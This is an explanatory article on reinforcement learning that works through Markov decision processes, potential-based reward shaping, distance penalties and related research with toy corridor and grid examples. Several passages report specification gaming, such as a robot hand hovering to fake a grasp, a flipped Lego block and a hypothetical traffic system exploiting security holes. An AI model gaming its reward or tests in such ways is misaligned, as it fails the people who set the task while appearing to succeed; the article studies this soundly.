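# Reward shaping, distance penalties and action masking for objectives that are hard to specify

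## Rewards, policies and the gap between what is written and what is wanted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. The reward is a number, and a designer decides what earns it. This suits tasks that already come with a number, such as the score of a game. Much of what people want from machines has no such number, so the designer usually has to write an approximation and then tries to improve it. Reward shaping adds extra reward for signs of progress. A distance penalty subtracts reward as the agent gets further from a goal or from some trusted behaviour. An action mask prevents the agent from choosing certain actions.

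Some of these additions only help the agent learn the objective the designer has already written. Others replace it with a different one, sometimes without the designer noticing. Telling the two apart requires a few formal terms.

### The Markov decision process

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe it as a loop: at each time step the agent observes a state and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. A full description of an MDP has five parts:

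- a set of states, s;
- a set of actions, A(s), available in each state;
- transition probabilities, p(s′ | s, a), for the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function, r(s, a, s′), for the reward that this transition pays on average;
- a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one.

"Markov" means that the next state and reward may depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. States and actions can otherwise be as elaborate as the designer likes, but the reward is always a single number. For an agent that runs a bioreactor, a state might be a long list of sensor readings, and an action might be a target temperature and stirring rate.

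A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning means changing the policy. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, with the later ones discounted:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The value function of a policy is the return to expect from a state if the agent follows that policy from there on:

V^π(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s], with actions chosen by π.

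The Q-value, or action value, is the return to expect if the agent takes a particular action a now, whatever π would have chosen, and follows π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a], with later actions chosen by π.

An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats in any state, and there may be several. When two reward functions have the same optimal policies, an agent that learns perfectly will behave equally well under either, even if one is far easier to learn from.

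### A corridor of five cells

A corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, is enough to show most of the effects that matter. The agent starts in cell 2 and can move one cell left or right at a time; a move left from cell 0 leaves it where it is. Entering cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run from start to finish). Every other move gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

An agent that walks straight to the goal takes two steps. The step into cell 3 gives a reward of 0 and the step into cell 4 gives a reward of 1, so the return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. An agent that first steps left and then turns round takes four steps, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. Only the discount factor penalises the detour, as no reward term does so. With γ = 1, both routes would have a return of 1.

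Sutton and Barto illustrate the same point with an exercise. A designer gives a maze-running robot a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and the robot gets no better at escaping. The likely reason is that every escape earns the same return, however long it takes, so the reward leaves out the designer's preference for a quick escape.

For the corridor with γ = 0.9, these are the values under the optimal policy, which is to move right everywhere:

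| Cell | Value | Q-value of left | Q-value of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.729 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.656 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 4 (end) | 0 | – | – |

Each Q-value is the immediate reward plus 0.9 times the value of the next cell. For example, moving left from cell 2 gives a reward of 0 and leads to cell 1, so its Q-value is 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Values are lower under a worse policy. If the agent chooses every move by coin toss, cell 2 has a value of only about 0.47.

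With this table, the agent would need no further training, since it could pick the action with the higher Q-value in each cell. But it starts training without the table and has to estimate the Q-values from experience. Until it happens to reach cell 4, every move gives it the same reward.

### Why objectives resist being written down

That last problem is the mildest, because the written objective may be right. The corridor has a sparse reward, meaning one that is zero almost everywhere. This hardly matters with five cells, because a coin-tossing agent gets from cell 2 to cell 4 in 14 steps on average. In a corridor of 101 cells, starting from the middle, the average is 7,550 steps. The problem is more serious in chess, where the natural reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. A beginner that loses every game to a strong opponent gets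 −1 every time, whether it blundered on move five or held out for sixty moves, so it can't use the reward to tell its better games from its worse ones.

Other difficulties make the written reward wrong, and more training does not help with those.

Sometimes no sensor measures the quality the designer wants. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object. People judged its attempts, and a reward model (a program trained to predict such judgements) supplied the reward. The agent learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the person watching. The reward measured only whether the hand appeared to hold the object from one angle, though in most ordinary attempts a hand that appeared to hold the object would have been holding it.

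In other tasks the measurements are available but the designer cannot list all the exceptions. In another case that Krakovna and colleagues collected, the designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. Flipping the red block upside down also raises that face, and is easier than lifting the block onto the blue one. A fuller description would require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Each requirement rules out one wrong solution, but the designer has no test for when the list is complete. Designers tend to omit requirements that never occurred to them. Krakovna and colleagues describe a hypothetical traffic optimisation system whose designers assume, without saying so, that the routing infrastructure has no security holes for the system to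 use.

Other objectives have several aims that conflict. Since the reward is a single number, the designer has to decide how much each aim counts relative to the others. Sutton and Barto use the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Each can earns a reward of 1, and running the battery flat, which means somebody has to rescue the robot, brings a penalty of 3. When the battery is low, the robot can search for cans, wait for people to bring them, or recharge, which gives no immediate reward. Suppose that searching brings in two cans on average and waiting brings in one, and that the agent counts only the next reward. Searching on a low battery is then better than waiting if the battery has more than a 0.8 chance of surviving the search. If the penalty is 30 instead of 3, the threshold rises to about 0.97. The size of the penalty therefore affects how often a person has to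 rescue the robot, yet probably nobody in the office could have said in advance whether a rescue should count as much as three cans or thirty.

Real tasks usually combine these problems. A household robot should tidy the kitchen (which it rarely finishes, so the reward is sparse), leave it pleasant to be in (which no sensor measures), keep the letter under the newspaper (an exception), and be quick without being noisy (a trade-off).

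### What the designer wants and what the designer writes

The intended objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can write it down. The base reward is the reward function as the designer first wrote it, before adding anything. A proxy reward is any written or learned reward that stands in for the intended objective, such as the height of the Lego block's bottom face or the reward model that scored hovering as grasping. In the corridor, the base reward captures the intended objective exactly if the designer only wants the agent to reach cell 4 quickly. Outside toy examples, it is safer to assume that the base reward is a proxy.

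Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on the written objective while failing the intended one. Researchers who work on language models usually call it reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues defined it formally in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Under their definition, a proxy is safe only if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return.

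The word "gaming" misleadingly suggests that the agent is cheating. The agent has no access to the intended objective, so it cannot knowingly violate it. Krakovna and colleagues put the fault in the specification, not in the learning algorithm. They point out that a loophole is good news for someone testing algorithms, because the algorithm has found a high-scoring solution that its makers had missed. Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol, astonished human experts much as the flipped block must have surprised its designers. The surprise in Go was welcome because the written objective, winning, was also the intended one.

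Better algorithms can make a slightly wrong reward function more of a problem, because they are more likely to find the loophole in it. A weak algorithm may never find the loophole and may settle on something close to what the designer had in mind. The same reward function can therefore work for years and then fail after an upgrade to the agent.

### Where the designer can step in

A designer who sees a gap between the base reward and the intended objective can convey more of that objective in three ways. In the corridor, the designer could add a small reward for entering cell 3, since it is on the way. They could subtract a penalty at every step proportional to the agent's distance from cell 4. Or they could leave the reward unchanged and remove "left" from the permitted actions. The can-collecting robot already has such a restriction: its action set includes recharging only when the battery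 is low, because recharging a full battery would be foolish, so the robot spends no time learning to avoid it.

Sutton and Barto argue that the reward should express what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program that earns extra reward for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when that loses the game. They would put guidance on how to reach the goal into the agent's initial policy or its initial estimate of the value function, which the agent can revise as it learns.

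The rule is sound but harder to apply than it looks. The same chapter describes a robot arm that receives a reward of 1 for each object it puts in place and a small penalty for jerky movement. If the owner wants smooth motion because jerks wear out the joints, the penalty is part of the objective and belongs in the reward. If the designer merely believes that smooth arms place objects more reliably, the penalty is advice about method, and it will hold back an agent that could work faster with a few jerks. The formula is the same in both cases, and the designer may never have decided which objective they meant.

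For extra rewards, at least, this difficulty has a mathematical solution. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a form of added reward that leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

### Skinner's pigeon

The word "shaping" comes from animal training, where the psychologist B. F. Skinner used it for rewarding successive approximations to the desired behaviour. Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping* traces the first attempt by hand to 1943, on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis, where Skinner and two students taught a pigeon to bowl by swiping a small wooden ball with its beak. They first faced the sparse reward problem, because they waited a long time for a swipe to reward and none came. They then began to reward anything that faintly resembled a swipe, at first just a look at the ball, and within minutes the bird was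 hitting it.

The word "shaping" first appeared in print in 1951, in an article by Skinner in *Scientific American*. A writer for *LOOK* magazine doubted the article's claims about how easily one could train a dog, so he brought Skinner a Dalmatian named Agnes and asked him to train her to run up a wall. Skinner taped horizontal stripes to the wall and rewarded Agnes with meat for raising her head past a low stripe, then only for passing successively higher ones. She was running up the wall within twenty minutes.

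Skinner kept raising the standard, a detail that tends to get lost when shaping is applied to machines. Once Agnes could reach one stripe reliably, he stopped rewarding her for it, so she had no reason to stay there. In reinforcement learning, the designer more often adds a fixed extra reward that stays in place throughout training. The agent can then keep collecting that reward for the halfway behaviour, and whether it gains by doing so depends on the reward's exact form.

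## Reward shaping and the condition under which it leaves the best policy unchanged

In its most general form, a shaping term is an extra reward, F(s, a, s′), which can depend on the state, the action and the next state. The agent then learns from the sum

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′)

instead of from the base reward r alone. The states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor stay as they were. The designer hopes that a policy which does well under r′ will also do well under r. Two early attempts went wrong at exactly this point.

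### A bicycle and a soccer robot

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but "did not punish it for driving away from it". The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The reward for progress caused this behaviour, because the agent collected it on the half of each lap that brought it closer to the goal and rode away on the other half without a penalty.

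A soccer-playing robot failed in a similar way. Its trainers rewarded it for touching the ball because possession matters in soccer, and it learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as it could.

The extra reward had changed which policy was best, and both agents had learned policies that suited the new reward.

### The corridor with a bonus

The five-cell corridor is enough to reproduce the circles. As before, the agent starts in cell 2, entering cell 4 pays 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for every step towards the goal. An agent that walks straight there gets 0.5 for entering cell 3 and 1.5 for entering cell 4, which makes a return of 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.85. An agent that steps back and forth between cells 2 and 3 for ever gets the bonus on every other step:

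0.5 + 0.9² × 0.5 + 0.9⁴ × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) = 2.63

The best policy is now never to reach the goal. Even a single detour increases the return, since an agent that steps left, turns round and then walks to the goal collects a third bonus and gets 1.95.

In this corridor, finishing remains the best policy as long as the bonus is below about 0.27. That limit depends on the task and the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 it falls to about 0.02, and without discounting no bonus is small enough to be safe, because collecting it forever adds up to more than any finite reward for finishing.

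### Paying for the change in potential

The obvious fix is to penalize the agent as much for moving away from the goal as it is rewarded for moving closer. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* environments, a set of navigation tasks, the agent receives a reward at each step equal to a constant times the decrease in its distance from the goal. With this kind of reward, a bicycle that rides in a circle gains almost nothing per lap. It may still gain a little, because the penalty for moving away comes after the reward for moving closer, and discounting gives the later amount less weight.

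*Policy invariance under reward transformations* gives a form that takes care of the discounting as well. The designer picks a function Φ(s), called the potential, that assigns a number to every state. The shaping term is the discounted change in that number:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In potential-based shaping, the designer chooses a potential Φ over the states. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) compares the potential to a landscape in which the agent earns reward for going uphill and loses it for going downhill. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, for any Φ, a policy is optimal under the shaped reward if and only if it is optimal under the base reward.

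In the corridor, a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal, which is −4 in cell 0, −2 in cell 2 and 0 in cell 4. The step from cell 2 to cell 3 then pays 0.9 × (−1) − (−2) = 1.1, and the step back costs 0.8. The last step, into the goal, pays 1 on top of the base reward of 1. The returns for three ways of behaving are:

| Behaviour, starting in cell 2 | Base reward | Bonus of 0.5 | Potential |
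|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.9 | 1.85 | 2.9 |
| One step left, then to the goal | 0.729 | 1.95 | 2.729 |
| Back and forth for ever | 0 | 2.63 | 2.0 |

The bonus reverses the order of the three. The potential adds exactly 2 to each.

### Why the potential cancels

Take any run of the agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The shaping terms contribute this to its return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

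The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The same happens with every later state, so after T steps only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term approaches zero as T grows. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. In the corridor, the starting state has a potential of −2, so every return rises by 2.

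Averaging over all the runs that a policy might produce gives

Q′^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s) and V′^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s),

where the prime marks values under the shaped reward. The sign is easy to get wrong. A state with a high potential has a lower value after shaping, because an agent that starts there has less left to climb. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, subtracting it cannot change which action has the highest Q-value, and the optimal policies stay the same.

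The identity holds for every policy π, so the theorem also applies to policies that are not optimal. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best possible return under the shaped reward also falls exactly 0.05 short of the best possible return under the base reward.

This half of the result is older than reward shaping in machine learning. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus established a similar result in 1975 as the transformation method, and also described changes to the transition probabilities that preserve the optimal policy.

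### What "necessary" means

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that potential-based terms are the only safe ones if the designer knows nothing about the environment. Any other shaping term makes a worse policy come out best under some transition probabilities and base reward. People tend to overstate this result. Such a term need not do harm in the designer's actual environment, and a bonus of 0.2 in the corridor does none.

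A three-state example shows where the troublesome environment comes from. Suppose that the agent can go from state x to the terminal state e either directly or through y, and that F ignores the action. The agent collects F(x, e) in shaping reward on the direct route and F(x, y) + γF(y, e) on the indirect one. If these amounts are equal for every x and y, then setting Φ(s) = −F(s, e) gives F(x, y) = γΦ(y) − Φ(x), so F is potential-based. If F is not potential-based, the amounts must differ for some x and y. When one route is better under the base reward by less than this difference, adding F can make the other route better. For instance, the corridor's bonus of 0.5 would add 0.5 on a direct route and 0.95 on one with two steps towards the goal, so it would reverse any advantage of the direct route smaller than 0.45.

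The original proof places few restrictions on the environment's transitions. *Reward Shaping* credits Jenner and colleagues (2022) with a similar converse under weaker assumptions. A designer who knows the environment well can safely use other shaping terms, but has to check each one against that environment and check again if the environment changes.

### When the episode ends

The cancellation leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) behind, and in an episode that stops after T steps this term does not shrink to zero. It acts as an extra reward or penalty that depends on the state in which the episode ends. To avoid this, the potential has to be zero in every terminal state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) takes this condition from earlier work by Grześ and notes that it also applies to the last state reached when a time limit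 cuts the episode short.

Adding a constant to the reward for every step can change the best policy, even though it favours no cell over any other. Suppose the designer adds 0.2 per step in the corridor. Walking to the goal now returns 1.28, and wandering for ever returns 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, so the agent never finishes. As Müller and Kudenko note, adding a constant c is the same as using a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state, which is −2 here. The problem arises because cell 4, the goal, also has a potential of −2. If the designer sets that potential to zero, the last step adds 2 instead of 0.2, walking to the goal returns 2.9, and finishing is again the better policy.

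### A head start for the learner

A shaping term that cancels over a whole run can still change the order in which the agent learns things. Wiewiora's 2003 note shows exactly how for the Q-learning algorithm. A Q-learner keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each step, it moves the entry for the action it took a small part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

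Wiewiora compares two such learners. One receives the shaping term and starts with some table Q₀. The other receives no shaping, but its table starts at Q₀ + Φ. The shaped learner corrects its estimate by a fraction of the error

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Moving each potential next to the Q-value for the same state turns this into

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)],

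which is the error of the unshaped learner. As long as they have the same experiences, both make the same corrections, and their tables always differ by exactly Φ. Nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions look only at the differences between Q-values within a state, so the two learners also behave identically. Wiewiora's practical advice for tasks with a manageable number of states is to forget about the shaping term and put the potential into the starting table, which is where Sutton and Barto wanted such guidance to go anyway.

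A potential is therefore a first guess at the values, and the best guess is the optimal value function, V*. With Φ = V* in the corridor, every step right has a shaped reward of 0 and every step left has a negative shaped reward, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. The designer has to use an estimate of V*, because anyone who knew V* would not need to train the agent. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* gives an example with a grid in which each step has a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time. An agent heading for the goal should get about 0.8 of a cell closer per step, so the potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a version where the agent has to collect four flags in order before it reaches the goal, the potential is minus the estimated time for the whole journey, multiplied by the fraction of the journey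 remaining.

### Turning advice into a potential

A fixed function of the state can't express everything a designer might want to tell the agent, so the designer may want to revise the potential during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this leaves the best policy unchanged if the shaping term subtracts the potential the state had when the agent arrived, even if that potential has changed by the time the agent leaves. The term becomes γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s), and the sum cancels as before. However, shaping is then no longer equivalent to setting the initial values in the agent's table.

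Potential-based shaping is less suited to advice about actions. Suppose an expert wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives both states a potential of 1. If that action leads from one of the states to the other, the change in potential is zero (with no discounting) and the advice disappears. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) used this example to motivate a method that was supposed to turn any reward function into potential-based form. The method builds on an extension in which the potential also depends on the action, so the shaped Q-value is Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a). The agent then has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions, because Φ(s, a) can differ between them.

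Their method learns the potential during training, as a second value function whose reward is the negative of the expert's advice. Once that function has settled, the change in potential equals the expert's advice on average. They argued that if the potential starts at zero, there is nothing to add back, and the agent can pick the action with the highest shaped Q-value. They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner. The advice was a reward of 1 for every move right or down. An agent that received this advice directly as a bonus got worse over 100 episodes as it learned to go round in loops. The agent with the learned potential reached the goal sooner than one with no advice.

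Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a flaw in the argument. Starting the potential at zero is not enough to preserve the optimal policy, and bad advice can leave the agent with a worse one. The original experiments had not tested for this. If the shaping term equals the expert's reward on average, the agent maximises the sum of the base reward and the expert's reward, which can have a different best policy from the base reward alone. The potential starts at zero but changes as it absorbs the advice, so a large correction must later be added back to recover the original best policy.

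Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction that restores the optimal policy, but with this correction good advice no longer sped up learning. Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged. It biases the agent's choice of actions towards the advice at the start of training, then gradually reduces the bias to zero. In their experiments, this sped up learning when the advice was good and still led to the optimal policy when the advice was misleading.

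### Whether it helps in practice

Most of the early evidence came from small problems such as grids and pole-balancing, where potential-based shaping often made learning much faster. In 2023 Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested it on a larger problem, a simulated MIT Humanoid robot learning to run with ten controlled leg joints. The base reward mainly rewarded matching a commanded speed and turning rate, with penalties for things like jerky movement and high torques. They added three common shaping terms, for staying upright, keeping the body at a height of about 0.6 metres, and holding the legs symmetrically. One version gave the robot these terms directly at every step, while another gave it only the change in them. They trained each version ten times and compared the results on the base reward alone.

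The potential-based version learned only slightly faster, but it was much less sensitive to the weights on the shaping terms, which makes it easier to tune.

Jeon and colleagues found that the discounted form made training unstable, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the γ, while the learning algorithm kept its discount factor of 0.99. They acknowledge that this technically gives up the guarantee that the best policy is unchanged. Without the γ, the terms no longer cancel completely, and each state after the first leaves behind a reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s), or 1% of its potential. The robot was in effect still receiving the direct reward for standing upright, at a hundredth of its strength. That probably accounts for part of the insensitivity to weights, since even a large error in a weight can have little effect when scaled down to 1%.

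The instability arises because shaping rewards can have the wrong sign. When potentials are large and positive, the discount can outweigh a small improvement. With γ = 0.99, an agent that moves from a potential of 50 to one of 50.5 has made progress, but its shaping reward is 0.99 × 50.5 − 50 = −0.005. With negative potentials, the agent can earn a positive reward for slipping back slightly. These errors cancel in the end, but the agent learns from them in the meantime.

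Müller and Kudenko show that even with a perfect potential, poor initial Q-values can greatly slow learning. They trained Q-learners to cross a 25 × 25 grid with Φ = V*, so that every optimal move had a shaped reward of zero and every other move a negative one. When all the Q-values started at 1, or all at −1, the agents had not converged after 100,000 training steps. Starting at 1 greatly overestimates every action, so the agent has to try them all, possibly several times, before the good moves stand out. Starting at −1 makes almost any move the agent tries first look like an improvement, so it may keep repeating a poor one. Agents whose Q-values started at zero converged quickly but took much longer to become stable.

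The last step causes a separate problem. Suppose the designer of the corridor uses the cell number as the potential, which seems as sensible as minus the distance, and correctly sets it to zero in cell 4. Entering the goal from cell 3 then gives a reward of 1 − 3 = −2, while stepping back to cell 2 gives −1.2. The optimal policy is still to finish, but the agent's first visit to the goal gives it the lowest reward it has received so far. Müller and Kudenko derive limits on the potential that prevent this. If the Q-values start at zero and the only reward is 1 at the goal, all potentials should lie between 0 and 1.

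Their remedy is to shift the potential by b/(γ − 1) in every non-terminal state. This adds b to the reward for every step except the last, and the designer can choose b to compensate for the starting Q-values and for any constant reward per step. The shift is most useful with neural networks, where setting the starting Q-values by hand is difficult. Because the potential of terminal states has to stay at zero, the last step carries a large extra reward or penalty, and the agent may rush to end the episode, whether well or badly, or avoid ending it. Müller and Kudenko therefore consider the method less suitable for short episodes and for tasks where it matters how the episode ends.

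Current systems also tend to change the shaping term while the agent is learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of such methods, including ones guided by human feedback or large pretrained models. It separates shaping terms added to the task reward from methods that replace the task reward. It also examines when the guarantee holds under common engineering practices. For instance, many systems store old experience in a replay buffer and reuse it for learning. If the stored rewards come from an earlier potential, the amounts that the agent gains and later loses may no longer match. Bahrpeyma considers it an open question how fast a shaping term can change before it destabilises the learner.

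### Advice or objective

Potential-based shaping can speed up learning, but it cannot correct an incomplete base reward. From any given starting state, the potential shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, so a bad policy that scores higher than a good one under the base reward also scores higher under the shaped reward, by the same margin.

A shaping potential would not have made flipping the Lego block a worse choice for the robot. Its designers could have given a potential of 5 to every state in which the red block is the right way up. Ignoring discounting, the robot would then lose 5 when it flipped the block, but it would lose the same 5 at the end of the episode if it kept the block upright, because the terminal state has a potential of zero. The potential therefore doesn't change how the two compare, and flipping is still easier. To discourage flipping, the designers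 would have to reward an upright block without taking the reward back later. This would change the objective, as they want, but it is also the kind of reward that sent the bicycle round in circles.

A term that leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment and under every base reward cannot add anything to the objective, and no better theorem could change that. A designer who wants to add to the objective has to give up the guarantee and check by other means whether the new term does what it should. For example, the robot arm's penalty for jerky movement can go into a potential if it is only meant to guide learning, since a wrong hint there only slows training. But if smooth movement is part of the objective, the penalty has to stay in the reward, and the designer has to accept the risk of weighting it badly.

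This guarantee covers only the optimal policy. Real agents stop training long before they reach it, and what they have learned by then depends on the potential. Müller and Kudenko's unconverged agents are good evidence of this. Potentials can also settle ties. If two routes through a house are equally short and one of them passes a vase, the base reward does not distinguish between them. A potential that is higher along the other route in a sense expresses the designer's preference about the vase, because the agent will probably learn that route first and then have no reason to switch.

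A potential is a fragile way to express a preference, however. If the vase is moved so that the route past it becomes one step shorter, the base reward favours that route. The potential may delay the agent in discovering this, but more training or a better algorithm will bring the discovery closer. The designer would be relying on the agent not learning too well. The training scores would not reveal the problem, because the gap between a policy's return and the best possible return is the same with or without the potential. A switch to the route past the vase would therefore appear as an improvement.

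## Penalties for distance from a goal

Many designers add a term that lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping: a penalty, charged at every step, for being far from the goal. This standing penalty has the form

F(s, a, s′) = −c · d(s′, goal),

where s′ is the state the agent has just reached, d is its distance from the goal and c is a weight. An agent that stands still two metres from the goal pays 2c again at every step. If the designer rewarded the change in distance, c · [d(s) − d(s′)], the same agent would get nothing.

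The penalty is popular because it is dense, so the agent gets feedback from its first move, and because it takes one line of code. It also seems to express what the designer wants, the agent at the goal soon. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Keeping Your Distance* that many tasks already define success as being within some distance of the goal, so the designer can often use that distance as a reward without a new measurement.

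On an open floor this usually works, because every step that reduces the distance also shortens the trip. Obstacles break that connection.

### A pocket behind a wall

Suppose the agent stands at the closed end of a dead-end passage on a grid. The goal is two cells to its right, behind a wall. To reach it, the agent has to go two cells left, one up, four right and one down. The designer counts the distance in cells across and up, as if there were no walls. The agent therefore starts at distance 2 and passes through distances of 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 on its way out. With c = 1 and no other reward, the total discounted costs are:

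| Behaviour | Cost with γ = 0.9 | Cost with γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the pocket for ever | 20 | 10 |
| One step out, then back for ever | 21 | 11 |
| Three steps out, then back for ever | 27.3 | 16.0 |
| Leave and reach the goal | 17.2 | 13.6 |

Leaving the pocket is the best policy with a discount factor of 0.9, but with 0.8 it is better for the agent to stay there forever, because leaving brings larger penalties early and smaller ones only later. The best policy changes at a discount factor of about 0.88.

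A large enough reward for reaching the goal can make leaving the better choice again. With γ = 0.8, a reward on the eighth step is discounted to 0.8⁷, or about 0.21, of its size, so the goal reward has to be more than about 17. If the goal reward is 1, as in the corridor, the designer has to keep c below about 0.06.

A time limit can have the same effect as discounting. Without discounting, the agent receives a total penalty of 22 for taking the way out and a penalty of 2 for each step it stays. In a ten-step episode, it has time to reach the goal but still does better by staying, because its total penalty is then 20.

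Rewarding the plain change in distance does not solve this because, as with the humanoid robot, the terms do not fully cancel without the γ. For any run that ends at the goal or goes on for ever, they add up to

d(start) − (1 − γ) × (total cost under the standing penalty),

so the two rewards rank such runs in the same order. With γ = 0.8, leaving the pocket returns 2 − 0.2 × 13.6 = −0.72, while staying returns 0. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which contains a proof of the same point for a robot's estimated progress, uses the name "Semantic Trap" for this effect.

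The two rewards differ when an episode can end somewhere other than the goal. Suppose the pocket contains a hole, also at distance 2, and falling into it ends the episode. Under the standing penalty, the agent receives a penalty of 2 for the fall and nothing afterwards, which is far less than the total penalty for walking to the goal. If the designer rewards the change in distance instead, the fall earns 0, and with γ = 0.9 walking out earns 0.28.

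### When the right policy is out of reach

With γ = 0.9 and no hole, leaving scores higher than staying under the written reward, but the agent may never discover this. Stepping out and turning back scores lower than staying, and turning back later scores lower still. The agent doesn't get closer to the goal than it was at the start until its seventh move. A learner that makes small changes to its policy, and keeps those that raise its score, will probably learn to stay where it is.

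More exploration or a better algorithm can help such a learner, but not when γ = 0.8, because staying is then the best policy. Potential-based shaping with −d as the potential fixes only the case where the wrong policy is optimal. With γ = 0.9, it would still give the agent 0.2 for staying in the pocket and −0.7 for the first step out.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) reports three tasks that a simulated robot arm failed to learn from distance rewards: pushing a box to a target, sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The arm failed at all three both with a penalty for the object's current distance from the target and with a reward for the change in that distance.

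The researchers suggested two reasons. The shaped reward was very different from the condition for success, which was only that the box be near the target at the end. The reward also penalized the arm for moving the box the wrong way, which an arm often does before it can control the box. In some runs, the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

The same learning algorithm solved all three tasks almost perfectly with a success-or-failure reward and a method for learning from failures. The method replays a failed attempt as if the target had been the place where the object ended up, so the attempt counts as a success at a different task. It requires a way to tell which goal an attempt achieved, but no distance reward.

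### Balancing one attempt against another

Trott and colleagues kept the distance penalty but changed how the agent learns from it. They mostly gave the reward only at the end of an episode. It was 1 for success and otherwise minus the final distance from the goal. Because the agent receives the penalty only once, no other final state can earn more reward than the goal, but the agent can still get stuck in a local optimum on the way.

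Their method, Sibling Rivalry, runs the agent twice from the same start towards the same goal. A successful run still scores 1. Any other run scores

min[0, −d(end, goal) + d(end, sibling's end)],

so it gains by ending far from where its sibling ended. Suppose that one run stays in the pocket. If the other also stays, it scores −2. If it ends in any of the first five cells on the way out, it still scores −2, because its distances from the goal and from the pocket rise and fall together. In the sixth and seventh cells it scores 0. Leaving therefore no longer costs the agent anything.

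However, the run that stayed also scores well, getting 0 if its sibling ended at least two cells away. The method therefore ignores whichever run ended closer to the goal, unless that run succeeded or ended within a threshold, ε, of its sibling.

In a 10 × 10 maze, agents trained with Sibling Rivalry found the goal in all five training runs. Agents trained with the plain distance reward never found it and kept ending up in a corridor at the top of the maze. Those trained with hindsight replay found it in one run of five. In a U-shaped maze with a simulated ant-like robot, the plain distance reward failed again. With hindsight replay, the robot found the goal in three of five runs but never reached it reliably.

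In another of their tasks, the agent had to copy a pattern on a 13 × 13 grid by switching pixels on and off, and the distance was the number of wrong pixels. The agent never needs to increase this distance to succeed. Early in training, however, switching on a pixel at random usually makes a correct pixel wrong, so agents with the plain distance reward learned not to switch any. Sibling Rivalry prevented this, though agents trained with hindsight replay also learned the task quickly. In a Minecraft building task, the agent with the plain reward stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. With Sibling Rivalry, it learned to build the target structures accurately, but Trott and colleagues did not compare other methods on that task in detail.

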